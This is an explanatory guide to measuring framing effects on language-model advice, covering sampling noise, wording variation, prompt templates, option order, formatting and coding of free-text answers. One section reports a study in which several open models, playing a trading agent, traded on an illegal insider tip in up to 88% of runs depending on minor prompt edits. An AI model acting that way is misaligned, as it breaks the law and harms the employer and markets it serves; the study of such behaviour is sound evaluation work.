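# How to tell whether framing changed an AI model's advice or the answers only varied by chance

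## Why one answer per prompt cannot show a framing effect

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in reply to a prompt, and many people now ask them for advice. In the survey for *AI Financial Advice* (2026), a study of how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model advises households on saving and investing, 48% of respondents had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months. Researchers have started to test whether such advice depends on things that should not matter, such as framing, which is how the same facts are described. For example, a treatment that succeeds in 80% of patients also fails in 20%. Advice affected by framing might favour the treatment under the first description but not under the second, even though the facts are the same.

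If you ask a model a question once in each framing and its recommendation changes, the framing may not be the cause. The recommendation can also change when you repeat the same prompt, or when you reword a phrase that has nothing to do with success or failure. One answer per prompt cannot show whether the change came from chance, incidental wording or the framing.

### Advice as a distribution

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary because the program that produces the text draws each word at random. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain that a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In their example, "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase, and repeats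 the process with new probabilities. Each word affects the probabilities of the words after it, so an early difference can grow. For example, an answer that happens to open with "Yes" will usually go on to argue for yes.

A tester might ask a model the delay question: should a regulator require a 90-day delay before a company releases a new AI model? If the tester could collect an unlimited number of answers to one exact prompt, perhaps 70% would recommend the delay and 30% would not. The 70% is the model's *recommendation rate* for delay on that prompt, the probability that an answer recommends that option. For written advice, a tester has to estimate the rate by sending the same prompt many times in separate conversations and taking the share of answers that recommend the delay. An *answer* is one response to one prompt, a single draw from the distribution that makes up the model's advice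 on the question. *Sampling noise* is the variation between answers to an identical prompt. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not fully remove the noise in practice, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Single answers can change while the overall pattern stays the same. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommend a party to each of 6,022 German voters, using only the voters' positions and priorities on three issues. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of them. If a second run gave one voter in seven a different party, with as many voters moving to each party as away from it, more than 800 people would receive different advice although nothing about them had changed, and the AfD's share would still be 29%. These shares are measured across voters, not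 across repeats of one voter's question, but in both cases two single answers can differ even when the rates are the same.

The amount of noise depends heavily on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers to each. Differences between answers to the same prompt accounted for about 34% of the variation in how many ideas the models produced, while differences between prompts accounted for only 4%. With one answer per prompt, an experimenter would have mistaken much of that noise for an effect of the prompts. Advice can be far steadier than creative work. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven models twice what percentage of a client's savings to hold in stocks,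 and the figure moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The financial study mentioned above found more variation: five runs of the same prompt gave recommended stock shares with a median standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 6.5 points. In that study, the model wrote its advice as free text and a second model turned it into numbers.

Even with newer models, a tester has to measure the noise on the question at hand. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment and a gamble that pays 20 tokens half of the time, and measured the payment at which each model switched from one to the other. The standard deviation of this switching point between runs was less than 0.04 tokens for three of four current models, but 0.31 for Claude Opus 5. Newer OpenAI models were also generally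 steadier than older ones. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute this steadiness to newer models' tendency to calculate the expected value of the gamble, which is the same each time. No such calculation settles the delay question, so a model that is steady on gambles may well be unsteady on policy.

### Frames and wordings

Gain-loss framing comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked two separate groups of students to choose between the same two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. In the group that read a description in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the programme with the certain outcome, compared with 22% in the group that read a description in terms of deaths.

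A *frame* is one of several ways of presenting the same facts and options. For the delay question, suppose outside testers have examined comparable AI models. The good-news frame is that they found no serious fault in 80% of those models, and the bad-news frame is that they found a serious fault in 20%. A *wording* is one exact prompt text, and many wordings can express the same frame. For example, "outside testers found no serious fault in 80% of comparable models" and "in 80% of comparable models, outside testers found nothing seriously wrong" both express the good-news frame.

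Models respond to wording as well as to framing. *Wording variation* means differences in recommendation rate between wordings of the same frame. The *framing effect* is the difference in recommendation rate between frames, averaged over the wordings that could express each. A tester who writes one prompt per frame compares two particular texts, which also differ in incidental phrasing unrelated to good or bad news.

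These accidents can look like an effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 switched its answer in 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender the same and paraphrased a sentence in each question instead, the model switched its answer in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. The gender result on its own was therefore no evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

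### How often two single answers disagree

Suppose a tester asks the delay question once in each frame. Let p1 be the recommendation rate for delay under the good-news prompt and p2 the rate under the bad-news prompt, and sort every answer into "delay" or "not delay". The two answers can disagree in two ways. The good-news answer may recommend delay while the other does not, which happens with probability p1(1 − p2), or the reverse may happen, with probability p2(1 − p1). Adding the two gives

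P(disagree) = p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1)

If both rates are 0.5, the frame makes no difference, but the formula gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the two answers still disagree half the time by chance alone. When both rates equal p, the formula simplifies to 2p(1 − p). This is also the *same-prompt disagreement*, which is how often two answers to an identical prompt recommend different things, and it is the baseline for any other comparison.

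| Rate in good-news frame | Rate in bad-news frame | Framing effect | Chance that two single answers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | none | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | none | 18% |
| 55% | 70% | 15 points | 48% |
| 80% | 100% | 20 points | 20% |

The last two columns show that a larger framing effect does not necessarily mean more disagreement between paired answers. The largest effect in the table occurs with nearly the least disagreement, and the most disagreement occurs where there is no effect. In the third row, a single pair of answers would agree 52% of the time, which would hide the effect. The answers would differ in the direction of the effect (delay only under bad news) 31.5% of the time and in the opposite direction 16.5% of the time.

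Asking many different questions once in each frame does not fix the problem with the share of changed answers, because every question adds chance disagreements. The direction of the changes is more useful. Subtracting the formula's two terms instead of adding them gives p2(1 − p1) − p1(1 − p2) = p2 − p1, which is the framing effect. Chance alone produces roughly as many changes in one direction as in the other, so a lopsided count is evidence of something other than sampling noise.

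In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 high-stakes scenarios from medicine, finance, careers and consumer rights. They collected one answer per frame and allowed the recommendations "yes", "no" and "uncertain". The recommendation differed between the gain and loss frames in 32.4% of matched sets, but most of those differences could have been chance variation. In a smaller test on 32 scenarios, with three answers to each prompt, answers from different frames disagreed substantially more often than answers within one frame. The changes in the main test also went mostly one way. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,982 went from "uncertain" under gain to "no" under loss, or from "yes" to "uncertain", whereas chance would have produced about as many in each direction. One answer per prompt can therefore reveal an average shift over a large collection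 of questions, but it cannot show that the frame changed the advice on any particular one.

### The delay question in numbers

For a single question, a tester can collect many answers in each frame and compare how often each frame gets a given recommendation. In this invented example, a tester writes five wordings of the delay question in each frame and collects 20 answers to each wording, 200 in all. The table gives the number of answers, out of 20 for each wording, that recommend the delay.

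| Frame | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news (no serious fault in 80%) | 5 | 14 | 9 | 16 | 11 | 55 of 100 |
| Bad news (a serious fault in 20%) | 18 | 9 | 16 | 11 | 16 | 70 of 100 |

For the fifth good-news wording, 11 of 20 answers recommend delay, so the estimated recommendation rate is 55%. Another 20 answers to the same prompt might well have given 9 or 13. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate. For a share p out of n answers, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Here that is the square root of 0.55 × 0.45 / 20, or about 0.11, so the estimate is typically within about 11 percentage points of the true rate but will sometimes miss by more.

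A *confidence interval* gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The simplest method extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives 33% to 77%. The score method, which works better with few answers, gives roughly 34% to 74%. So the twenty answers are compatible with a model that usually advises against a delay and with one that recommends it more than two-thirds of the time.

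By the same method, a single answer that recommends delay gives an interval from about 21% to 100% for the rate at which the model recommends it, and a single answer that does not gives an interval from 0% to about 79%. One answer of each kind, from different frames, is therefore consistent with a model that recommends delay at the same rate in both frames, even though the advice appears to have reversed. That rate could be almost anywhere between 21% and 79%.

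These intervals cover only part of the uncertainty. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) ran every prompt 30 times and used a related score method to calculate intervals for the gaps between frames. They caution that their intervals mainly reflect variation between runs of the prompts they used, not uncertainty about new scenarios. Similarly, the interval of 34% to 74% applies to one wording and doesn't show what the model would recommend if the tester had phrased the good news differently.

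In the invented data, the rate for delay within the good-news frame runs from 25% (5 of 20) to 80% (16 of 20), depending on the wording. The standard error is about 11 points, so chance would not easily produce a spread that wide. A tester who used only the first wording in each frame would have found that bad news raises the rate for delay by 65 points, while using only the second wording would have shown that bad news lowers it by 25 points.

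Over all ten wordings, the model advised delay in 55% of answers under good news and 70% under bad news, a gap of 15 points. A framing effect could have produced this gap, but so could an unlucky choice of wordings, because the 100 answers in each row come from five texts with very different rates. A proper test has to compare the gap with the differences between wordings of the same frame, as well as with sampling noise.

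## Writing prompts that change the frame and nothing else

A fair test of framing needs two sets of prompts that give the same facts and ask the same question, with only the frame differing between the sets. Within each set, the wording varies in incidental ways so that the tester can see how much those differences affect the answers. The tester first fixes the facts, options and question, then writes the frames and several wordings of each. People then check that each pair of prompts gives the same information, and the tester randomises the order of the options.

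### Fixing the facts and writing the frames

The tester starts with a fact sheet, which the model never sees. For the delay question, the sheet records that outside testers examined comparable AI models and found a serious fault in 20% of them and no serious fault in the other 80%. The two frames describe the same evidence because every examination had one of these two results. If some had been inconclusive, a serious fault in 20% of models would no longer imply that the other 80% were found to have none.

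The sheet also fixes the options (require a 90-day delay, or allow the release now) and the question. A reworded question can easily become a different one. *BiAxisBias* (2026) used five wordings to ask models whether they agreed with a set of statements. It banned words such as "true", "plausible" and "acceptable" from all five, because they could turn a question about agreement into one about facts or approval. Rewording the delay question carries the same risk, since a model can consistently answer yes to "Would a delay be acceptable?" and no to "Should the regulator require a delay?"

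A tester can then change the prompt in three ways without changing the facts.

| Kind of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | "Outside testers found no serious fault in 80% of comparable models." | "Outside testers found a serious fault in 20% of comparable models." |
| Paraphrase | "Outside testers found no serious fault in 80% of comparable models." | "In 80% of comparable models, outside testers found nothing seriously wrong." |
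| Format | The facts in a paragraph, with the options in a sentence | The same words as a bulleted list, with the options marked (A) and (B) |

A paraphrase or a format change only produces a new wording of the same frame. The frame is the only change under test.

### Several wordings from shared templates

Prompts that differ only in synonyms may make a model look steadier than it is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested several wordings of a prompt that asked a model to label texts. Synonyms moved the results by about 3 percentage points, which chance could explain. Turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points, and restructuring the clauses moved them by 8 to 28 points, depending on the comparison. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), heavy reordering of a prompt's words was more likely to affect the output than light edits. Test prompts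 should therefore vary in structure as well as vocabulary, for example by putting the question first or last, or by opening with either the testers or the percentage.

A *template* is a sentence pattern with a slot for the framed fact. The tester should fill each template twice, once with each framing of the fact.

| Template | Good-news frame | Bad-news frame |
|---|---|---|
| Testers first | "Outside testers found no serious fault in 80% of comparable models." | "Outside testers found a serious fault in 20% of comparable models." |
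| Percentage first | "In 80% of comparable models, outside testers found no serious fault." | "In 20% of comparable models, outside testers found a serious fault." |
| Question first | "Should the regulator require a 90-day delay, given that outside testers found no serious fault in 80% of comparable models?" | "Should the regulator require a 90-day delay, given that outside testers found a serious fault in 20% of comparable models?" |

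Suppose that putting the question first raises the recommendation rate for delay by 20 points whatever the frame. If the tester uses that template only for bad news, the results show a 20-point gap even if framing has no effect at all. If the tester uses it in both frames, the 20 points appear on both sides and cancel. In symbols, let *a* be the rate for an average template under good news, *t* the amount by which a particular template raises it, and *d* the framing effect. Then

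good-news rate = a + t

bad-news rate = a + t + d

and the difference is d, whatever the value of t. The cancellation is exact only if the template has the same effect in both frames. A template that ends on the percentage might make bad news more prominent than good news, for instance. In that case the difference between frames varies from template to template, and the average over the templates estimates the framing effect. Zhang and colleagues built their 2,880 prompts by filling fixed templates in this way.

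Whole scenarios should also be written in both frames. Chandramouli and Gernand began with four: a disease outbreak and a threatened reserve fund, both described as gains, and a storm and a wildfire, both described as losses. Any difference between the answers to gains and losses could have come from the topics, since models might be more cautious about outbreaks than about storms. The researchers therefore added a *mirrored scenario* for each one, with the same facts in the opposite frame. A tester who combines the delay question with a question about recalling a drug should likewise write both questions in both frames.

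### Checking that each pair says the same thing

The people who check the prompts have to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, which depends on context. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as texts that share a meaning even if their words and structure differ. It gives borderline examples, such as "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub", which are paraphrases only if the club was a nightclub.

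Drafts of the delay question can fail in the same way. The good-news draft "80% of comparable models have no serious fault" is a stronger claim than the one in the fact sheet, because testers can miss a fault. "Outside testers raised serious concerns about 20% of comparable models" is a weaker claim, because a concern is not yet a fault. If the test used either draft, a change in the advice could be a sensible response to different evidence.

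Zhang and colleagues had two people check that, in every scenario, the gain and loss versions posed the same decision, gave complementary probabilities of the same outcome, kept the context and consequences the same, and added no other hints about severity. They revised the scenarios that failed and checked them again. Software can confirm that the percentages add up to 100, but a person has to look for changes in wording, such as "concerns" replacing "fault". A tester can also give each checker only one version and a blank fact sheet to fill in, because checkers who see both may use one to fill a gap in the other and not notice that the model will lack that information.

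Such a gap may have affected the mirrored outbreak scenario. The original's safe option saves 200 of 600 people for certain and leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. In the mirrored version, 400 people will die for certain. When models could first read extra details about the options, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of runs of the mirrored outbreak and GPT-4o in 66%, while both chose it at least 96.7% of the time in every other scenario. Without the outbreak topic, the difference between frames was 0 to 1 point for GPT-4.1 and 1 to 3 points for GPT-4o. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that the two versions may not read as exact complements. They also point out that the outbreak resembles Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, which may have been in the models' training data. Both are good reasons to write new scenarios instead of borrowing famous ones.

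### Randomising the order of the options

The order in which a prompt lists the options can affect the answer. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), researchers tested 15 models on 138 questions about the ordinary meaning of words, a task that comes up when courts interpret legal texts, and asked each question in nine ways. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and question, some variants led to one judgment and some to the opposite one. Reversing the order of the answer choices or adding a negation was enough to shift the judgments.

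If "require the delay" always came first in the bad-news prompts and second in the good-news prompts, a tendency to pick the first option would look like a framing effect. With 20 answers per wording, the tester can avoid this by collecting ten in each order. Chandramouli and Gernand chose the order at random on every run, which also works but can leave a small imbalance by chance. Because the two orders are different prompts, the tester should record which order produced each answer and measure same-prompt disagreement only among answers that share an order.

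### How much formatting matters

Formatting can easily differ between frames by accident, for example when a tester pastes one prompt from a word processor and types the other by hand. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that this can affect results in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They compared ten equivalent prompt formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, varying the separators, spacing, capitals and list markers. For LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The median difference across models and settings was 7.5 points.

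Some later tests found large swings from even smaller edits. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried 30 different characters as the separator between worked examples in a prompt and changed nothing else. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, moved by 18 to 29 points in three small open models. GPT-4o scored 33% when the separator was a question mark and 79% when it was an at sign. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was no steadier than one with 8 billion. However, *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison of plain text and three structured formats on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was always best, and more capable models were less sensitive to the format, though still affected by it.

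Some of these swings come from the way researchers score the answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) compared five output templates, the instructions that tell a model what form its answer should take. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven tasks, five times per template, for a total of 140,000 answers. The gap between the best and worst template averaged 2 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76 points for Phi-4. Much of Phi-4's gap came from the template that required JSON, a data format that programs can read. Phi-4 usually put extra formatting marks in front of the JSON, so the scoring program could read fewer than 3% of these answers and counted the rest as wrong.

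Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of the sensitivity in earlier studies was of this kind. They gave seven models 12 versions of the instructions on six benchmarks and scored the answers in two ways. One method compared the probabilities the model assigned to the fixed answer options. The other used a second model to judge whether each answer matched the correct one. For Gemma-2 on a set of science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 versions was 28 points with the first method and 0.5 points with the second. Sclar and colleagues also scored their main results by comparing the probabilities of fixed options, so part of their 76 points may have the same origin. Hua and colleagues tested different models on different tasks, so their results cannot show how large that part is.

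A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers, which matter more to someone seeking advice. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some versions and wrong under others. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%. The team ran each prompt only once, but it had the models always pick the most probable next word, which removes most of the sampling noise, so most of these changes probably came from the instructions.

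Two studies that repeated their prompts found that answers vary more when the wording changes than when it stays the same. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) put 402 questions to four models in seven equivalent wordings and collected five answers to each wording. Cases where one answer was right and the other wrong were more common between two wordings than within one. Even when the models always picked the most probable word, repeated answers to the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. The extra disagreement from wording can be small, though. In *BiAxisBias*, pairs of answers disagreed in 7.0% of cases when the wordings differed and in 4.2% when the prompts were identical.

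Comparing unequal numbers of calls can exaggerate the effect of wording. In the BiAxisBias data, the answer changed at least once across all five wordings in 17.1% of cases, but five wordings offer more chances to disagree than the three identical calls in the baseline. BiAxisBias also compared three wordings with three identical calls, and the answer changed in about 4 percentage points more cases with the different wordings. Even that difference is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 9 points when the eight models are treated as the independent units.

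For the delay question, a tester should use the same format in both frames or, as with any other template, test every format with both frames. The output template needs particular care because the model may break a strict one more often after bad news than after good news, and losing the unreadable answers can create a gap between the frames.

### Small edits that moved decisions

Most of this evidence concerns questions with a right answer. One group of testers studied a decision, using a published scenario in which the model plays a trading agent for a struggling company and receives an illegal tip about a merger. They wrote 36 variants that kept the dilemma but changed the names, the sentence structure, the punctuation or the whole text, and ran each variant 300 times on seven models. The GPT and Claude models never traded on the tip. The other four, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral and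 Qwen families, often did, and three of them traded on it 0% of the time with one version but between 70% and 88% of the time with another.

The testers repeated identical prompts, so they could compare these changes with sampling noise. With 300 runs, the standard error of a rate is at most about 3 percentage points. Six batches of 300 runs on the original text also differed far less from one another than the variants did. Llama-3.3-70B broke the law in 43% of runs when its employer was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when the employer was called Phoenix Asset Management, a gap too large to be due to chance.

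Some edits may have been less superficial than a change of company name. One full rewrite also changed the stock's loss from 7% to 8% and renamed the trading agent from Alpha to Gekko, the name of the crooked financier in the film Wall Street. That name might well suggest to a model how the character should behave. The original text also produced more violations than the variants on average, possibly because the models had seen it in training.

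In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) changed one sentence of the prompt. Seven models played a game in which each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, and the prompt included a pre-filled choice. In one condition that choice was 26 tokens, which no sensible strategy would produce. GPT-5.4 chose 26 with a probability of 0.27 when the next sentence was "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want", and 0.88 when it was "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another".

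Montero-Porras and colleagues obtained the probability of each number directly from the model's output in a single call, rather than repeating identical prompts. This avoids the noise of drawing answers one by one. It works when the answer is a single number and the model does not reason first, but it would not work for a page of written advice. The researchers did not measure whether a second identical call would return the same probabilities. A change from 0.27 to 0.88 is probably too large for variation between identical calls to explain, but smaller gaps in their results are harder to interpret.

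The four versions of the sentence were not all paraphrases. One read "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number", which adds a recommendation, so a model that gives weight to it is using information that the other versions do not contain.

### Variants that add information

Political vocabulary makes it especially easy to add information by accident. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions on contested political topics that differed only in their loaded terms, and asked ten models each version five times. One pair asked whether the United Kingdom should give military help to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion", or to "the Kiev regime" in response to "Russia's special military operation". Changing the terms reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models,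 which their developers publish for others to run, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. All ten models moved towards the side whose vocabulary the question used, in multiple-choice answers and in free text.

The result shows that models respond to loaded vocabulary, but not that they answer equivalent questions differently. "Unprovoked" is a claim about how the war began, and "regime" implies that a government is illegitimate. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the terms can carry presuppositions, and they treat those as part of the political signal under test. A tester of the delay question would have the same problem with "a 90-day safety check" and "a 90-day bureaucratic hold-up", because the first implies that the delay serves a purpose and the second that it does not. In a test of good news against bad news, all prompts should use a plain term such as "a 90-day delay".

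Details about the people involved can also change the question. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also placed a short biography of the user before each question. Models gave more liberal answers to users who called themselves liberal than to those who called themselves conservative, by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. For the delay question, "I run a small AI company" and "I advise the regulator" describe people with different interests, so good advice for them may differ. The country can matter too, because one country's regulator may have the staff to use the 90 days for further tests while another's does not. A tester can study any of these changes, but a difference in the answers would not be a framing effect. To keep them out of a framing test, the tester puts the role and the country on the fact sheet and uses the same ones in every prompt.

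### Why two sentences are not two frames

Even a carefully checked pair of prompts is only one of many possible pairs. Psychologists have known about this problem since 1973, when Herbert Clark described the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes it as treating particular pieces of language as fixed when they are a sample of what the experimenter could have used.

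*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark used. One experimenter gives participants a language task with randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds that the nouns score reliably higher. Another uses different randomly chosen words and finds, just as reliably, that the verbs score higher. Each result holds for the words tested, but neither supports a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general.

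A tester who writes one good-news sentence and one bad-news sentence has the same problem. With ten thousand answers to each, the tester would know the two recommendation rates almost exactly, but the difference between them could still come from the particular wording rather than the frame. In the invented data on the delay question, each frame has five wordings, which makes 25 possible pairs. Bad news raises the observed rate for delay in 16 pairs, lowers it in 5 and makes no difference in 4. Depending on the pair, the change ranges from −35 to +65 points.

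Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that stressing the model's freedom to choose reduces the pull of a pre-filled number, which they measure as how much pre-filling the number adds to the probability that the model chooses it. But they wrote only one sentence in that style. In the shared-resource game, that sentence lowered the average pull from 0.53 to 0.42 compared with the "pre-selected" sentence, while the "pre-filled" sentence, a near-paraphrase of the "pre-selected" one, raised it to 0.70. The effect they attribute to the style is therefore smaller than the difference between the two near-paraphrases. The reduction was larger in a second game, from 0.41 to 0.15, but it came from the same sentence, so the evidence about the style in general remains thin.

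Real tests with more than one wording show the same instability. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models on a political questionnaire in English and Spanish. Only one model's economic answers shifted reliably between the languages with the official wording, but four models' answers did with a paraphrased questionnaire. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each of their original scenarios and measured the framing gap separately for each version. Without the extra details about the options, the gap differed between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. With 60 runs per frame in each version, chance could explain a difference of 7 points but not one of 50.

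To fix this, the tester writes a sample of several wordings in each frame, makes them as varied as real users' questions, and reports the average framing effect across them. Collecting more answers to the same two sentences cannot substitute for this, because it reduces only the sampling noise. The tester should also choose the wordings before seeing any answers. Otherwise, they could try ten pairs and report only the one with the largest gap, such as the 65-point effect in the invented data, even though every sentence had passed its check.

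## Turning written advice into recommendations that can be counted

In the invented data on the delay question, every answer either recommends the delay or does not, but a real answer might list arguments on both sides, suggest 30 days instead of 90, and advise the regulator to consult experts. Before a tester can estimate a recommendation rate, someone has to assign each answer to a category. This step is called *coding*. The tester can avoid most of this work by making the model pick an option, but requiring a choice can change the advice.

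### Three answer formats

| Format | What the prompt asks for | What the tester loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | One option and nothing else | Conditions, doubts and reasons |
| Choice plus explanation | A label and a short reason | Some realism, and certainty that the label matches the text |
| Free text, coded afterwards | Ordinary written advice | Accuracy, because the coder makes mistakes |

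A forced choice needs no coding, and the counts are easy to compare across prompts. However, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues warn that multiple-choice answers may partly reflect a tendency to agree with whatever statement the prompt presents, and that free text is closer to the way people normally use chatbots. Researchers disagree about which way fixed options push the results. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, reviews earlier comparisons. In one, models' choices looked close to random after the researchers adjusted for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural effects grew stronger when the researchers removed the fixed options. A tester therefore can't assume that a forced choice shrinks or inflates a framing effect by a known amount.

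The answer format can even reverse a comparison between models. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) put the same 360 questions to three small open models as multiple-choice questions, as statements to rate for agreement, and as open-ended questions, and collected ten answers to each version. Mistral's model was the most biased under multiple choice and the least biased in free text. They note that changing the format may also change the task, since rating one statement differs from choosing between two people.

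As a compromise, a tester can ask the model for both a choice and an explanation. Zhang and colleagues asked for a recommendation, scores from 1 to 5 for risk, actionability and confidence, and a brief explanation. The explanation lets a tester check whether the text supports the label, which it may not. When three people rated 280 of the answers, their ratings of how risky the answer made the action seem matched the model's own risk scores fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was only 0.31 between their ratings of directiveness and the model's actionability scores, and 0.41 between their ratings of certainty and its confidence scores.

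Free-text answers come closest to what a user would receive, but they often don't commit to one option. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In early trials, most models frequently replied that both options were possible, so the researchers limited answers to two sentences and told the models to recommend exactly one action. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, then matched each answer to action 1, action 2 or neither. Even with these instructions, Gemini could not identify a choice in 4% of answers.

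That instruction resembles a user's demand for a clear answer. It suits a study of which way a model leans, but it is less suitable for a framing test, because if the model hedges after bad news and commits after good news, a prompt that forbids hedging hides the difference. For the delay question, a tester who wants to know what ordinary users would read should collect free text without the instruction, and can add a second run with it to see which way the hedged answers lean.

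### Answers that recommend nothing

Hedged answers need their own category because the result can depend on how the tester counts them. Suppose another model gives 100 answers to the delay question in each frame. Under good news, 40 recommend the delay and 60 recommend release. Under bad news, 40 recommend the delay, 20 recommend release and 40 give no clear recommendation. If the tester counts unclear answers as "not delay", the rate for delay is 40% in both frames and the framing seems to have no effect. If the tester excludes them, the rates are 40% and 67%. Neither result shows that bad news cut recommendations for release from 60 to 20 without increasing recommendations for the delay. Nearly all the changes that Zhang and colleagues recorded were also moves into or out of "uncertain".

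The tester should code "delay", "release" and "no clear recommendation" separately, and calculate each rate as a share of all answers. Refusals also need their own label. "It depends on whether the fault could injure people" gives a regulator a criterion for deciding, so it should not be counted with "I can't advise on regulation". Merzlyakova and colleagues' coding model put refusals, hedges, off-topic replies and correct observations that a question had no answer into a single "unknown" category. A tester can merge separate labels later, but cannot split a merged category without reading the answers again.

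Refusals can also make a model look stable. A model that refuses every time recommends delay 0% of the time in both frames, so it shows no framing effect and no disagreement between answers to the same prompt, but it has given no advice whose stability could be measured. Merzlyakova and colleagues had a similar problem with questions that don't give enough information to settle the answer. Their scoring treats "unknown" as unbiased, and the models gave that answer more often in free text. They caution that the lower scores may show less *measured* bias, not less bias. A framing test should report the share of refusals in each frame beside the recommendation rates. Where most answers are refusals, the results don't support any conclusion about stability.

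### Text-similarity scores

A tester can measure how much the texts of the answers differ instead of sorting the answers into categories. BERTScore, a common tool for this, uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" and beside "loan". It then pairs each word in one text with the word in the other that has the closest numbers, and averages how close the pairs are. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0 on the rescaled version.

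Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) measured inconsistency as one minus this score in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They first checked the measure on answers to general-knowledge questions, which GPT-4o mini edited in several ways.

| Edit | Average of one minus BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.08 |
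| Restructure sentences, same meaning | 0.17 |
| Change the meaning, keep the wording as close as possible | 0.37 |

On this basis they took a value of 0.25 or more to imply some difference in meaning. They then asked five models to advise a president during a naval crisis, collected 20 answers to the same prompt and averaged the measure over all pairs of answers. Every model's answers differed by more than synonyms or restructuring would explain. The method doesn't require a list of options written in advance, which is useful when the range of possible advice is wide.

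The score doesn't show which way the advice moved, because comparing answer A with answer B gives the same number as comparing B with A. One pair of GPT-4's answers scored 0.73. Both opened with diplomacy at the United Nations, but one then withdrew a damaged destroyer and held back further troops, while the other paid for automated defences and authorised non-lethal force. The score indicates that the texts differ a lot, but someone has to read them to see which is more aggressive. In the validation, adding one irrelevant sentence also raised the score, especially in short texts, so a stock disclaimer could look like a change of advice.

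Conversely, a small edit can reverse the advice while barely changing the similarity score. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small changes to sentences from Quebec statutes, such as replacing "must" with "may". A version of BERTScore gave the altered sentences 0.982 on average, compared with 1.000 for an identical sentence and 0.193 for an unrelated one. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a related score that compares whole passages. Two instructions that differed only in saying "Withhold the study drug" or "Administer the study drug" scored 0.96 against each other.

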